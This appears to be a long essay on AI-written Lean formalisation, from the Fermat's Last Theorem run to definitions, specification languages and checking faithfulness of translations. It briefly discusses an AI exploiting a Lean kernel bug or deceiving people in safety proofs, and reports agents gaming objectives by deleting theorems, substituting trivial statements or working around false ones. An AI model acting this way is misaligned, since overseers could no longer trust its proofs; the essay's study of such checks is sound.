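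Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at about $100,000, or roughly $200 a page, which they think is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts. The cost would have been $430,000 without caching, which makes it cheaper for a model to reread text. About half of the input went to agents that the researchers had to abandon because of technical problems. They expect that better organisation could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten, even without better models.

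A few months later, contributors to Prove2Me formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for choosing between options with unknown rewards. The formalisation was 151,000 lines long but needed only six agents and two consumer subscriptions.

| Formalisation | Lines of Lean | Agents | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 days | $100,000 at metered prices |
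| Bandit algorithms textbook (Chen and colleagues) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 days | $400 in subscriptions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 13 million | Dozens | 11 days | $300,000 at list price, for output only |

The table exaggerates the fall in price. A subscription is a flat fee that may not cover the provider's computing costs, and the two books differ in difficulty. Still, using six agents for a job of this size instead of 30,000 is a big change. Three Anthropic researchers also used their personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

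The cost estimate for Fermat's theorem is probably too low. The Next Web multiplied six billion output tokens by the public price of a comparable model, which leaves out the cost of the tokens the agents read. In the Meta study, output accounted for only about $14,000 of the $100,000. If the proportions were the same, the Fermat run would have cost around $2 million at list price, more than Buzzard's grant. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than he was given. The run was far faster than people, but we can't yet say that it was cheaper.

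For a large project, though, even a short delay could save a lot of money. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the shared background needed to state most modern research theorems would fill 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At their price per textbook, formalising all of it would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If costs fell by a factor of three to ten, waiting would save most of that.

People in the field have adjusted quickly. Days after the release, a blogger at Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that nobody needs to write Lean by hand anymore and that the Fermat result "hardly caused a stir".

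### Whether machine proofs have to be unreadable

Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what might keep its proof out of Mathlib, and Claude gave a long list of reasons. The published files have no comments, and the names of minor results are machine-generated. About 40% of the theorems stated in the proof files exactly duplicate ones stated elsewhere. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, and found that the proof's files were typically much shorter. This is probably because Prove2Me gives each theorem its own file.

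Such a proof takes a lot of computing power and work to maintain. Building it from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When the team moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, they had to change 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. Buzzard had warned in February 2026, in a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), that a community that lowered its standards and relied on machines to keep everything working might soon face large bills. He added that the field had so much money that this might be solvable. A formal model of a changing world would need far more frequent repairs than a proof of a fixed theorem.

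At least some of the proof's length looks avoidable. In the same assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude reported that 31% of the proof's bytes are automatically generated opening code that keeps the settings for each proof fixed. One basic lemma is repeated in more than 300 files because the agents proved each theorem in isolation.

The agents in the Fermat run only needed Lean to accept each proof, so they had no reason to be brief. Much of the repetition therefore comes from how people set up the task, and it could probably disappear if people asked for something else. That weakens one reason to write proofs by hand now, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer. Choosing good general definitions is a different skill, and AI has a weaker record at it.

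### Errors in Lean itself

The claim that a proof's source doesn't matter depends on the checking software having no exploitable bugs. On 9 September 2026, five days after Anthropic's release, the security company Trail of Bits announced that it had found one in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a very short bogus proof of the theorem as "checked". The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.34.0-rc1.

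An AI system trying to finish a proof could in principle find and use such a bug. There is good evidence that this did not happen in the Fermat run. Prove2Me had compiled each proof only against the statements it relied on, so the team recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single Lean project. They also ran nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel that is written in another programming language and so is unlikely to contain the same bug. It accepted every step.

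The Next Web reports that Buzzard also checked for cheating by having an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then reading the roughly 100 lines it found. Those lines only defined a harmless shortcut. He concluded that a hidden trick was extremely unlikely because the code was plainly developing the mathematics that the proof needed.

It makes sense to require more than one independent checker for safety proofs, particularly if the AI system that writes the proof might benefit from deceiving people. This takes little extra work and doesn't depend on starting to formalise the world early.

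### What carries over to the world

Much of a world-formalisation project is mathematics. Its models would use probability, differential equations and control theory, and its guarantees would be theorems. Given the AI results of 2026, paying experts to write those proofs by hand or to formalise standard textbooks would be a poor use of money, so the case for waiting is convincing for this part of the work.

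The rest of the project lacks two things that made Fermat's theorem suitable for machines. The first is an agreed statement of the goal. Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of Fermat's theorem in terms of whole numbers, addition and powers, so Lean's comparator tool could confirm that Claude had proved exactly that statement.

This also made most of the intermediate definitions harmless. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that many intermediate results are narrower than those in the published papers, and that the definition of a modular elliptic curve differs from the one in the main source. Neither affects the final theorem, which doesn't mention elliptic curves. The theorem would be just as true if the agents had reached it through a strange definition.

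Unlike Fermat's theorem, a safety guarantee has difficult definitions in its conclusion, such as that of a pathogen. Prove2Me has people check a small core of each project, which consists of its goal, the definitions the goal relies on and the main intermediate results. Agents can then add thousands of other lemmas without human checking. The goal for Fermat's theorem was a single line, but the core of a world model might be most of the model.

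Formalising the world also lacks a reliable signal of success. The kernel could accept or reject each of about 30,000 proofs, so the agents could check their progress at every step. But it would not detect a wrong braking distance in a traffic model or a missing ½ in the formula for kinetic energy.

Even in mathematics, this signal is weaker for definitions than for proofs. The combinatorics textbook takes five pages to define an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution. Meta's agents formalised it in two different ways, and both were wrong. Agents proved lemmas that happened to be true of a faulty definition, and when a lemma came out false, they left counterexamples and comments but did not trace the problem to its source. The mistake was visible only because the textbook contained other results that a correct definition had to satisfy. A formal model of a crowd or a hospital has no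 such list of known results, so people would have to supply one by taking measurements or by agreeing on cases that the model must get right.

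## Choosing the definitions and the specification language

Someone can replace a proof in a formal library without changing anything else, because other theorems depend only on the statement it proves. Replacing a definition is much more disruptive. If biologists revise the formal definition of "pathogen" in the model for a DNA synthesis machine, every theorem that mentions pathogens changes meaning slightly. Some proofs will stop working, and people will have to reconsider what the other theorems now mean.

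Definitions also have to come before translation. To turn "no permitted sequence codes for a pathogen" into a formal statement, an AI system needs formal definitions of sequences, coding and pathogens. If the library lacks them, the system has to invent them, and it will tend to invent whatever suits the sentence it is translating.

Even in mathematics, definitions are a large part of the work. Krippendorf and colleagues report that in September 2026 Mathlib had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems, or roughly one definition for every two theorems. Some definitions take a long time to write by hand. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard describes spending most of 2025 with collaborators defining a single space of automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1960s and his project didn't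 strictly need it, but he wanted its main objects in Mathlib.

### What the language has to express

A water tank shows what a specification language for the world has to handle. A pump fills the tank through a valve, a controller opens and shuts the valve, and a town draws water from the bottom. The valve is either open or shut, but the water level changes continuously. The level sensor fails perhaps once in 10,000 readings, and engineers can estimate that probability from its history. During a fire or a heatwave, nobody may have good grounds for assigning probabilities to the town's demand, so a careful modeller gives only its possible range. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. If the controller is a neural network, the language has to describe that too. And since a waterworks has many tanks that feed one another, engineers need to build its model by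 connecting models of single tanks, without redoing all the proofs.

Languages already exist for most of these features separately. Engineers use differential equations for continuous change, Markov processes for chance, and hybrid automata for systems that switch between kinds of continuous behaviour. Ammann argues in ARIA's 2026 thesis that a toolkit built on any one of them would have too narrow a range of uses. The programme is looking instead for a common substrate, a more basic language in which people can define and combine these languages.

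The substrate should handle state spaces that are infinite, continuous or infinite-dimensional, as long as they are σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces (in ordinary space, closed and bounded ones) can cover the whole space. It should also support both probabilities and Knightian ranges. Ammann is betting on category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another and combine, because circuits, program syntax trees and hybrid automata can all be drawn as objects connected according to rules. Neural networks are easy to include in principle, since a network is a continuous function. The practical difficulty is keeping a network's internal structure visible so that other programs can store and analyse it efficiently.

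The definition of what counts as safe has to be in the same language. For the tank, a specification might require that the probability of an overflow within a year be below one in a million. It might instead require that the controller raise the probability of an overflow by no more than one in a million compared with doing nothing.

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this project to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed that databases store information in tables and that users state which facts they want and let the machine work out how to find them. SQL, the query language based on this idea, is still the standard. Engineers have rewritten the insides of databases many times since, but the tables and queries have stayed much the same. This is encouraging evidence that a good foundation can last. However, Codd had the advantage of seeing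 what people wanted from the large files that businesses already kept, whereas very few people have yet tried to prove anything about a formal model of a town.

### One tank, two models

Suppose the tank overflows when the water is 100 cm deep. The controller reads the level once a minute. It opens the valve if the level is below 80 cm and shuts it otherwise. The level rises by at most 8 cm a minute while the valve is open.

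A simple model sorts water levels into three bands: normal (below 80 cm), high (80 cm up to 100 cm) and overflow (100 cm or more). In this model, the reading after a normal or high one is always normal or high. No sequence of these transitions leads to overflow, and a program can confirm this by trying them all.

So far this is only a proof about bands. It applies to the water if the band model is a sound abstraction of the tank, meaning that the band model allows everything the tank can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define this in symbols. Let f be the rule that takes a detailed state to what can happen next, g the corresponding rule for the simplified model, and a the relation that links each detailed state to its simplified description. The abstraction is sound if

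f ; a ≼ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "do the first, then the second". On the left, the real system takes a step and then someone describes the result. On the right, someone describes the starting state and then the simplified model takes a step. The symbol ≼ requires the second route to allow everything that the first can produce. In their definition f and g give probabilities for the next state. Without probabilities, the condition is that a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every detailed state x.

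A tank at 79 cm, for example, can be at any level up to 87 cm a minute later. Those levels are all normal or high, and the model allows either to follow normal. At a high level the valve is shut, so the water can only stay where it is or fall. The condition therefore holds for every level below 100 cm, so the proof about bands also applies to the tank.

A second model keeps the level as a number, h, that changes over time:

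dh/dt = r·v − w.

Here r is the rate at which the pump raises the level, v is 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut, and w is the rate at which the town's demand lowers the level. The model assumes only that w is never negative. Suppose the controller reads the level every T minutes and the valve takes d minutes to shut. After the last reading below 80 cm, the valve can stay open for at most T + d minutes, so the water stays below 80 + r(T + d). The tank can't overflow if r(T + d) is at most 20.

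The models agree about the original tank, and the bands are easier to check. They come apart when the waterworks changes something.

| Change | Model with bands | Model with rates |
|---|---|---|
| A faster pump raises the level by 25 cm a minute | The old proof still passes, because the model contains no pump rate, but a tank at 79 cm can now overflow | 25 × 1 is more than 20, so the proof fails, as it should |
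| The faster pump, with readings every 30 seconds | Someone has to work out the possible steps again | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the tank is safe |
| The original pump, with a valve that takes 30 seconds to shut | The model needs extra states for a valve that is still closing | 8 × 1.5 = 12, so the tank is safe |
| A second tank, fed by the first | A band gives no flow of water to pass on | The first tank's outflow is the second tank's inflow |

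The obvious repair for the faster pump is to let overflow follow normal. The band model is then sound again but useless, because "normal" includes an almost empty tank, so the model lets even that tank overflow and no pump would pass.

The case in the first row does the most harm. An engineer who chose bands because they made the first proof easy would have a certificate that Lean accepts even though the tank floods. If a hundred other proofs use the same bands, someone has to redo them. AI agents might do that in an afternoon, but only after somebody has noticed that pump speed matters. But more detail doesn't always help, since a model that included every ripple in the water would be much harder to reason about and would give the same result.

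### How well AI chooses definitions

Choosing a model that will still work for the next pump means anticipating how people will use it. AI is weaker at this than at proofs, partly because Lean can't check whether a definition is suitable. Krippendorf and colleagues add that a good library depends on judgements about the project as a whole, and find that agents put results in the wrong place and prove lemmas that the library already has. The standards are also mostly unwritten. Experienced contributors can recognise a well-designed definition but have found it very hard to explain what makes it one, so nobody can simply give an agent the rules.

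The most detailed evidence comes from Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a theorem from algebraic geometry, already stated in Lean, together with a textbook proof. In nine working days the agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. One of them, a Lean expert, then reviewed the proof as though it were a contribution to a library. The agent had written 62 definitions of its own, and the reviewer thought only one was right.

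Many of the others were too narrow. One construction worked only for abelian groups, the algebraic objects used in this proof, although mathematicians will also want it for rings. Some were pointless, such as a name for the statement that n is less than the dimension of a space. The name is no clearer than the inequality, and using it stops Lean's simplification routine from recognising the inequality.

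The agent then spent two weeks responding to the review. It generalised the theorems that the reviewer had listed and reorganised the files, but its definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for a compact set of basic facts about one central concept, the agent added a lemma each time a later proof needed one, and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines. It did much better with a simpler concept. This evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author, and the models date from spring 2026.

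*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models more systematically. Each of five models wrote definitions for the basic concepts of eight theories, such as Markov chains and error-correcting codes. Another agent then tried to use them to state 410 later results, from simple properties up to recent research. A set of definitions passed only if none of the later results in its theory needed a workaround.

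When the models worked from textbook wording, 40% of the sets passed, and the best two models reached 50%. Faults often appeared late, affecting 6% of the simplest results and 13% of the research-level ones. After the researchers rewrote the definitions to spell out edge cases and unstated conventions, the average pass rate rose to 77.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed in all 16 attempts.

That last result suggests that the best models can write good formal definitions once somebody has worked out exactly what the informal ones should say. But the researchers had used the later results to decide which edge cases to include, and a model of a hospital or a power grid doesn't come with a list of edge cases.

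Pan and colleagues also found a cheap way to catch many faults early. An AI judge that saw only the definitions was 65% accurate at predicting whether they would pass, barely better than the 62% from always predicting a pass. When the judge also saw formal statements of some basic properties, without proofs, its accuracy rose to 85%. This added about 11% to the cost of writing the definitions.

### From the 2024 debate to libraries written by AI

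The Lean community had argued about much of this in December 2024. Jason Rute, who works on AI for mathematics, pointed out that an AI system could not prove an advanced theorem in Lean unless someone had already formalised the background or the AI did so as it went along. Myers (2024), in *Is Autoformalization needed?*, thought Mathlib might need to be 10 or 100 times larger, and suggested that graduate students could formalise their courses. Kim Morrison did not want to wait 50 years for this and thought autoformalisation was essential. Oliver Nash replied that the slow part was finding the right definitions, not translation. Authors choose definitions that suit where their own argument is going, but a library needs ones that work "no matter which direction we want to travel".

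AI settled Rute's question within two years, at least for known theorems. Although Mathlib had not grown tenfold, Claude formalised the missing background to Fermat's Last Theorem during the 11-day run. Nash's point has held up better, since Anthropic says the finished proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

Between these two events, Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib* what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a large library of poor code, and admitted that he had no coherent argument against such a library. He expected people to check the important definitions, which he thought would not take long. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formal computer science, disagreed, because he already spends a lot of effort checking definitions that AI has helped to write. Myers worried that waste would multiply, so that if the work at each level is ten times longer than necessary, a proof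 n levels deep could be 10ⁿ times too long.

Tau Ceti is an organised attempt at something similar, with stricter standards. It is a mathematical library in which AI agents write and review all the Lean code. People write the roadmaps, which set out what to formalise, and the review criteria, which require AI reviewers to check for mistranslated definitions and vacuously true statements. The project calls definitions by AI "a priori, untrustworthy" and hopes to build trust in them by proving many theorems that use them. It also follows Mathlib's design decisions wherever they apply, because experts reached them through years of use, so the library still relies on earlier human choices about definitions even though AI writes all its code.

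The approach is spreading. The *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nine packages that depend on the library, though some come from the same developers. One of them is Hex, a set of algebra programs for which people write the specifications and agents write the code and prove it correct. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, says Hex already competes with the best unverified software.

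Physlib, the corresponding library for physics, is closer to what a world-formalisation project would need. Its maintainers review the core library carefully and require every definition to have an explanation in terms of physics. A separate layer, PhyslibAlpha, accepts large or AI-generated contributions after a "one-look" review of whether they are mainstream physics, look reasonable and are in the right place. The maintainers don't promise to repair these contributions when they break. This seems sensible for definitions that nobody is sure about yet, since people can try them before anything important depends on them.

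Krippendorf and colleagues explain that Physlib also lets contributors attach assumptions to each theorem, rather than requiring one set of axioms for all of physics. A theorem might assume, say, that demand is never negative. Someone can later derive that assumption from a deeper theory, or replace it, without affecting unrelated results. This flexibility matters in electromagnetism, for example, because physicists describe it with fields or with potentials, and treat those as smooth functions or as more abstract geometric objects, depending on the problem.

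### Whether early choices last

The best argument for starting on definitions early is that some shared vocabularies have outlasted several generations of the methods that use them. Geneticists studying flies, mice and yeast founded the Gene Ontology in 1998 to describe what genes do in the same terms across species. It now has about 40,000 terms. Biologists at the time measured gene activity with microarrays. They now sequence RNA from individual cells, but still describe the results with Gene Ontology terms. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for medical records with more than 350,000 concepts, dates from 2002 but grew partly out of a list of terms that American pathologists published in 1965.

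These examples lasted, but many other vocabularies disappeared and nobody counted them. These also had users from the start, whereas Cyc's enormous vocabulary found few users outside its own company. They mostly classify things. A model for safety proofs also has to support calculation, which the tank's bands did not, so a poor choice does more harm.

Early mistakes can also be hard to fix later. Codd's theory treats a table as a set of facts, in which no row can appear twice, but SQL allows duplicate rows. Codd complained about this in 1988, and SQL still allows them because too much software depends on its existing behaviour.

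A language designed now might also suit the wrong users. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of formal models, but says today's proof tools suit people. ARIA's programme aims to store models as structured objects in a database so that many agents can work on separate copies and merge them, which is awkward with text files. The Lean FRO is already adapting Lean's error messages and automatic proof tools for agents. It now plans six months ahead instead of a year because the field is changing too quickly.

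Lean is some evidence against this worry. Its developers designed it for people, and AI agents became very good at it anyway, with Mathlib to learn from. A new language that suits agents better in theory would start with almost no examples.

The stronger reason not to worry much about lock-in is that changing a formal library now takes much less work. By 2023, volunteers had moved Mathlib, then about a million lines, from Lean 3 to the incompatible Lean 4, using a translation program and a lot of manual work. Agents now do much of this kind of maintenance. In AINTLIB, a number-theory library, a small group of Claude agents tidy the code, generalise theorems and keep up with changes to Mathlib. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes agents that break up generated proofs into reusable lemmas, making the proofs clearly more readable. Machines could probably now do most of the re-entry that people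 had to do when Cyc changed its language. However, Krippendorf and colleagues warn that AI-written proofs can depend on quirks of one proof assistant and be hard to move to another.

Agents can rewrite a library safely only if someone has told them what must stay the same. *OPAL* (2026) tested agents on improving 18 real Lean projects and rewarded results such as shorter code. An agent can shorten a project by deleting a theorem, so the researchers fixed the statements of each project's final results, which made up 5% to 19% of its declarations, and let the agents change the rest. The agents made larger improvements than people had made in single changes. Without the fixed statements, nearly half of the accepted improvements failed a later check of their meaning.

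A world-formalisation project could use the same division. For the tank, the fixed part might be the rule that water never passes the rim and a few cases that any acceptable model must get right, such as the 79 cm tank with the faster pump. Waterworks engineers can write these down now, mostly in ordinary language, and they would remain useful whether the model ended up using bands, rates or a language that nobody has invented yet. The thousands of supporting definitions can wait for better tools, or start as quick drafts that agents replace.

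Some changes would still be hard to make even then. Suppose a regulator has approved the waterworks because of a proof about "overflow", and insurers and neighbouring towns have relied on that approval. An agent could change the definition and repair every proof within hours, but the regulator, insurers and towns would all have to decide again whether to accept it. This is a reason to agree early on a few terms that many organisations will share, and to keep everything else out of official standards for as long as possible.

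## Checking that a formal statement means what its source says

Before a regulator can rely on a proof about "overflow", somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the waterworks' written rules. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and Lean can't check it.

A US tax rule shows how a translation can compile, have a valid proof and still be wrong. People who itemise their deductions can deduct the state and local taxes they have paid, up to a cap. For 2025 the cap is $40,000. It falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. (Married people who file separately have half of each amount.) Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had AI systems translate this rule and many others into Lean. Without the separate filers, and slightly simplified, it looks like this:

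`def cap (income : ℝ) : ℝ := max 10000 (40000 - 0.30 * max 0 (income - 500000))`

Someone with an income of $550,000 has a cap of $25,000. At $700,000 the subtraction gives minus $20,000, so the $10,000 floor applies. If an AI system then has to state and prove theorems about the deduction, Lean could accept every statement in this table.

| Fault | Formal statement | Where it departs from the rule |
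|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | If income is at most $500,000, the cap is $40,000 | It leaves out everyone whose cap is lower |
| Narrower definition | The deduction is the smaller of the cap and the state and local taxes paid, with "taxes" defined as income taxes | A homeowner who paid $8,000 in income tax and $9,000 in property tax can deduct only $8,000 instead of $17,000 |
| True of nothing | If income is above $600,000 and the cap before the floor is above $10,000, the taxpayer owes no tax | Nobody meets both conditions, so any conclusion would pass |
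| Too weak | The deduction is never more than $40,000 | A program that always returned zero would satisfy it |

Some faults are hard to see even for people who read Lean. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, ran into this while formalising a probability textbook. An early definition of variance compiled but did not require the averages in it to exist.

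In Mathlib, an integral that doesn't exist has the value zero, which could be disastrous in a safety rule. Suppose a machine's expected loss has to stay below $1 million. The machine has a one-in-two chance of losing $1 million, a one-in-four chance of losing $2 million, a one-in-eight chance of losing $4 million, and so on without end. Each possibility adds half a million dollars to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. A careless formal version of the rule would treat the expected loss as zero, and the machine would pass. Shum fixed this by requiring a proof that the average exists before anyone can use it as a number.

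### How often translations go wrong

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 formalise a textbook on solving differential equations numerically, a subject Mathlib barely covers. The agents fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements and wrote formal versions of another 12.

A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then checked whether each Lean statement implies the book's statement and vice versa. If both implications hold, the two statements are equivalent. If only the Lean statement implies the other, it is stronger than the original, which is usually fine. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the book's, the model marks it as divergent. Meek and colleagues ran the same test on the published output of two other systems, including the combinatorics textbook for which Meta's agents had proved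 every target result.

| Formalisation | Statements judged | Equivalent | Stronger | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis textbook | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Analysis texts, by a system called M2F | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% |
| Combinatorics textbook, by Meta's agents | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% |

The M2F figure means less than the others, because nearly all the informal statements in that comparison are descriptions that M2F generated itself.

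Some of the divergences are serious. One theorem in the numerical analysis book holds for square matrices of any size, but the agents proved it only for sizes one to seven, as seven separate theorems. The book defines three related quantities together, but the Lean version defined only one. Elsewhere the agents added conditions that the book doesn't have.

Two of the researchers regraded a sample of 20 verdicts and agreed with all ten favourable ones and eight of the ten unfavourable ones. If the same proportions held throughout, about a third of the numerical analysis statements, rather than 42%, would still be wrong even though the code compiled.

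In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) found similar problems in physics. One physics expert, working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, took a month and spent about $50 to produce FormalPhysics, a set of 200 university-level problems with solutions in Lean. The expert sent code back whenever it no longer seemed to match the original. All 200 solutions compile, but an AI judge classed only 72% of the formal statements as preserving the logic of the problem. For six existing collections of formalised mathematics, the same judge's figures ranged from 77.5% to 98%.

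More than three-quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs had replaced the physics with something simpler. In one, a quantum state, which is a vector in an abstract space, had become a single complex number. Lean verified only that a complex number times its conjugate equals its squared magnitude. In a problem about electric potential energy, the formal version assumed the physics, and Lean verified that x − 0 = x. Not all drift from the source was bad, since about a quarter of the solutions spelled out assumptions that physicists usually leave unsaid, for example that a denominator isn't zero.

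These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Meadows and colleagues also had a smaller model grade GPT-5.1's unaided translations of the 200 problems. It marked 28% of them as preserving the logic, while the main judge marked 76.5%. The two judges agreed much more on how the systems ranked than on their scores.

Meek and colleagues suspect that results were worse in numerical analysis than in combinatorics because Mathlib had so little of the necessary vocabulary. Their comparison can't establish this, since the systems and books also differed. But the explanation fits the physics results, where Lean had no ready-made notation for quantum states or vector calculus and the models substituted whatever would compile.

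### Translating with a vocabulary and without one

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) surveys translation into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and argues that researchers have been mixing up two tasks. In logical translation, the AI system gets a list of symbols with their meanings and only has to write the formula. In ontology extraction, the system has to work out what the symbols should be.

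Their example is the sentence "Every student passed some exam." One translation is

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))),

which reads "for every x, if x is a student, there is a y such that y is an exam and x passed y". Another is

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)).

Both versions are correct, but the second has no symbol for an exam, so nobody can use it to say which exam a student passed. A third version could include grades. The best version depends on what people will want to say later. The same choice arises for a DNA synthesis machine. A model with only the symbol Pathogen(s) can't express that a virus is harmless to people but destroys wheat, whereas a model with Infects(s, host) can.

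Brunello and colleagues conclude that the best models already do well when they have the vocabulary. They found no work on first-order logic that directly evaluates a vocabulary a model has invented. Researchers usually infer that the vocabulary was adequate if the formulas are correct.

Tax forms come with a vocabulary, since each box has a number, a name and an instruction for calculating it from other boxes. Han and colleagues turned 26 US forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with a separate function for each box. They ran the program on a set of human-written returns, and whenever it got a box wrong they had the model rewrite that function. Then they froze the program and tested it on 51 returns that accountants had written independently. With GPT-6, the program got every box on every return right. When models worked out the returns without writing a program, the best got 66% right,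 even with web search.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to leave translation to machines, but the forms had an advantage that most sources lack. Officials had already turned statutes into regulations, guidance and step-by-step instructions for ordinary taxpayers, so they had made most of the decisions about what the law means before the AI system started.

### Test cases and equivalence proofs

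A perfect score on test cases also doesn't rule out errors. The accountants' returns covered nearly all the boxes but only about 73% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take, so an error on an untested branch would not have affected the score.

Han and colleagues checked for such errors by picking 50 boxes at random and comparing Claude Opus 5.5's function for each with a reference version. An AI agent tried to prove that each pair gave the same result for every possible input. It succeeded for 43 pairs and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus's function was wrong in six of those seven, or 12% of the sample, although about 98% of its box values on the test returns had been right. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 24%, but even the low end is about twice the error rate on the tests.

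In the seventh case, the reference wrongly gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the official instructions specify $200,000. An equivalence proof covers every input, but it can show only that two formal versions agree, so it will succeed even if both contain the same mistake. It also requires a second version, and someone who already had a trustworthy one would have little reason to translate the source again. Two independent AI translations could partly solve this problem, since any input on which they differ would reveal a translation error or an ambiguity in the source.

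Equivalence tests can also reject correct translations. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a benchmark built from a logic textbook. Each model received a passage, the earlier Lean code and a template with the names to use. The best models matched the reference on only 20.3% of items. Among submissions that compiled but failed, most had expressions with the right shape but a different meaning. The true success rate is probably higher, because the checker accepts a translation only if it can establish that the translation is equivalent to the reference. The models also predate GPT-6.

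Even a perfect equivalence test couldn't establish what the symbols refer to. Brunello and colleagues point out that renaming every symbol in a formula leaves its logic unchanged. Nothing in the formula Cube(A) determines that "Cube" means a cube and not a room.

### Back-translation and AI judges

When there is no formal reference, a model can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language. The model isn't shown the original, so it can't copy the wording. A person or another model then compares the translation with the original. This method is good at exposing added assumptions and missing cases, because they appear in the translation. It is weaker when the fault is inside a definition.

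The largest trial of this approach is a library of research in economics and computation. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents had formalised 20 papers completely and four in part, producing 986,391 lines of Lean. Garg wrote none of the code. Each paper has a short file with its definitions and theorems but no proofs, so a reviewer can ignore the rest. AI judges compare back-translations of these statements with the originals and flag doubtful cases. They also review each paper as a whole, because judges that looked at one statement at a time had missed gradual shifts in meaning between statements.

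One theorem in the library is that a certain quantity is `JensenConvex`. Because of that name, a model will probably write "convex" in its back-translation whether or not the library defines the term correctly. Somebody still has to look up the definition, and most of the library's shared definitions have not been checked by a human.

Garg also built a dashboard where people can compare each Lean statement with the original and record a verdict, but reports that they have used it only a little. So nobody knows how many translations are faithful. This is a concern because mistranslations were the most common problem during the work. Agents sometimes assumed an intermediate result that they were supposed to prove. Since the same AI system wrote and judged the translations, it may also have misunderstood a paper in the same way both times.

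Using different models helps, but their verdicts can still be wrong. In the audit by Meek and colleagues, one company's model compared the Lean statements directly with the textbook, and another company's model compared back-translations of those statements with it. The two methods agreed on 73% to 78% of statements, so one of the two verdicts must have been wrong for about a quarter of them.

The direct judge made two mistakes in the regraded sample, both by treating a normal Mathlib convention as an extra assumption. In one, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and anyone using the definition then states that a suitable constant exists. Newer models would probably interpret this convention correctly.

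### Lemmas, counterexamples and expert review

People often discover faulty definitions when they try to prove familiar facts about them. For each concept that his textbook and Mathlib define differently, Shum has the agents prove a "bridge" lemma connecting the two definitions. For example, the textbook defines the integral of a non-negative function through simpler functions that take only finitely many values. A bridge lemma shows that this gives the same result as Mathlib's more general definition. If a mistranslation of the textbook's definition changed the integral, the lemma would be false and no proof of it would pass.

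This method misses any property that nobody thinks to test, and a failed proof can be hard to interpret. In the project by Feng and colleagues, agents left a condition out of a rule of logic. Under the rule, someone who has shown that an arbitrary object has a property can conclude that all objects have it, provided that the assumptions don't single out that object. Without this condition, one could go from "this tank is full" to "every tank is full". Lean accepted the faulty rule as a definition. The agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and couldn't tell whether the theorem was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert could trace the problem back to the missing condition, which the textbook states at the end of a long definition.

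The agents in this project searched for counterexamples to each statement before trying to prove anything from it, which catches many faults with little effort. Experts still spent about six person-months on the one textbook, dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. Agents often missed assumptions that the book had introduced many pages earlier. When they inherited a false statement, they tended to work around it instead of correcting it, and later results depended on the workaround.

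Expert review can catch almost any kind of mistake, including a misleading name or an assumption that no specialist would make, but few people know both the subject and the formal language. Garg gives the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, and admits to being unable to tell whether the definition is right. By contrast, in a separate library with the same name, by Bei and colleagues, a Lean expert writes the main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. This makes the library easier to trust but slower to build.

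### Weak specifications in software

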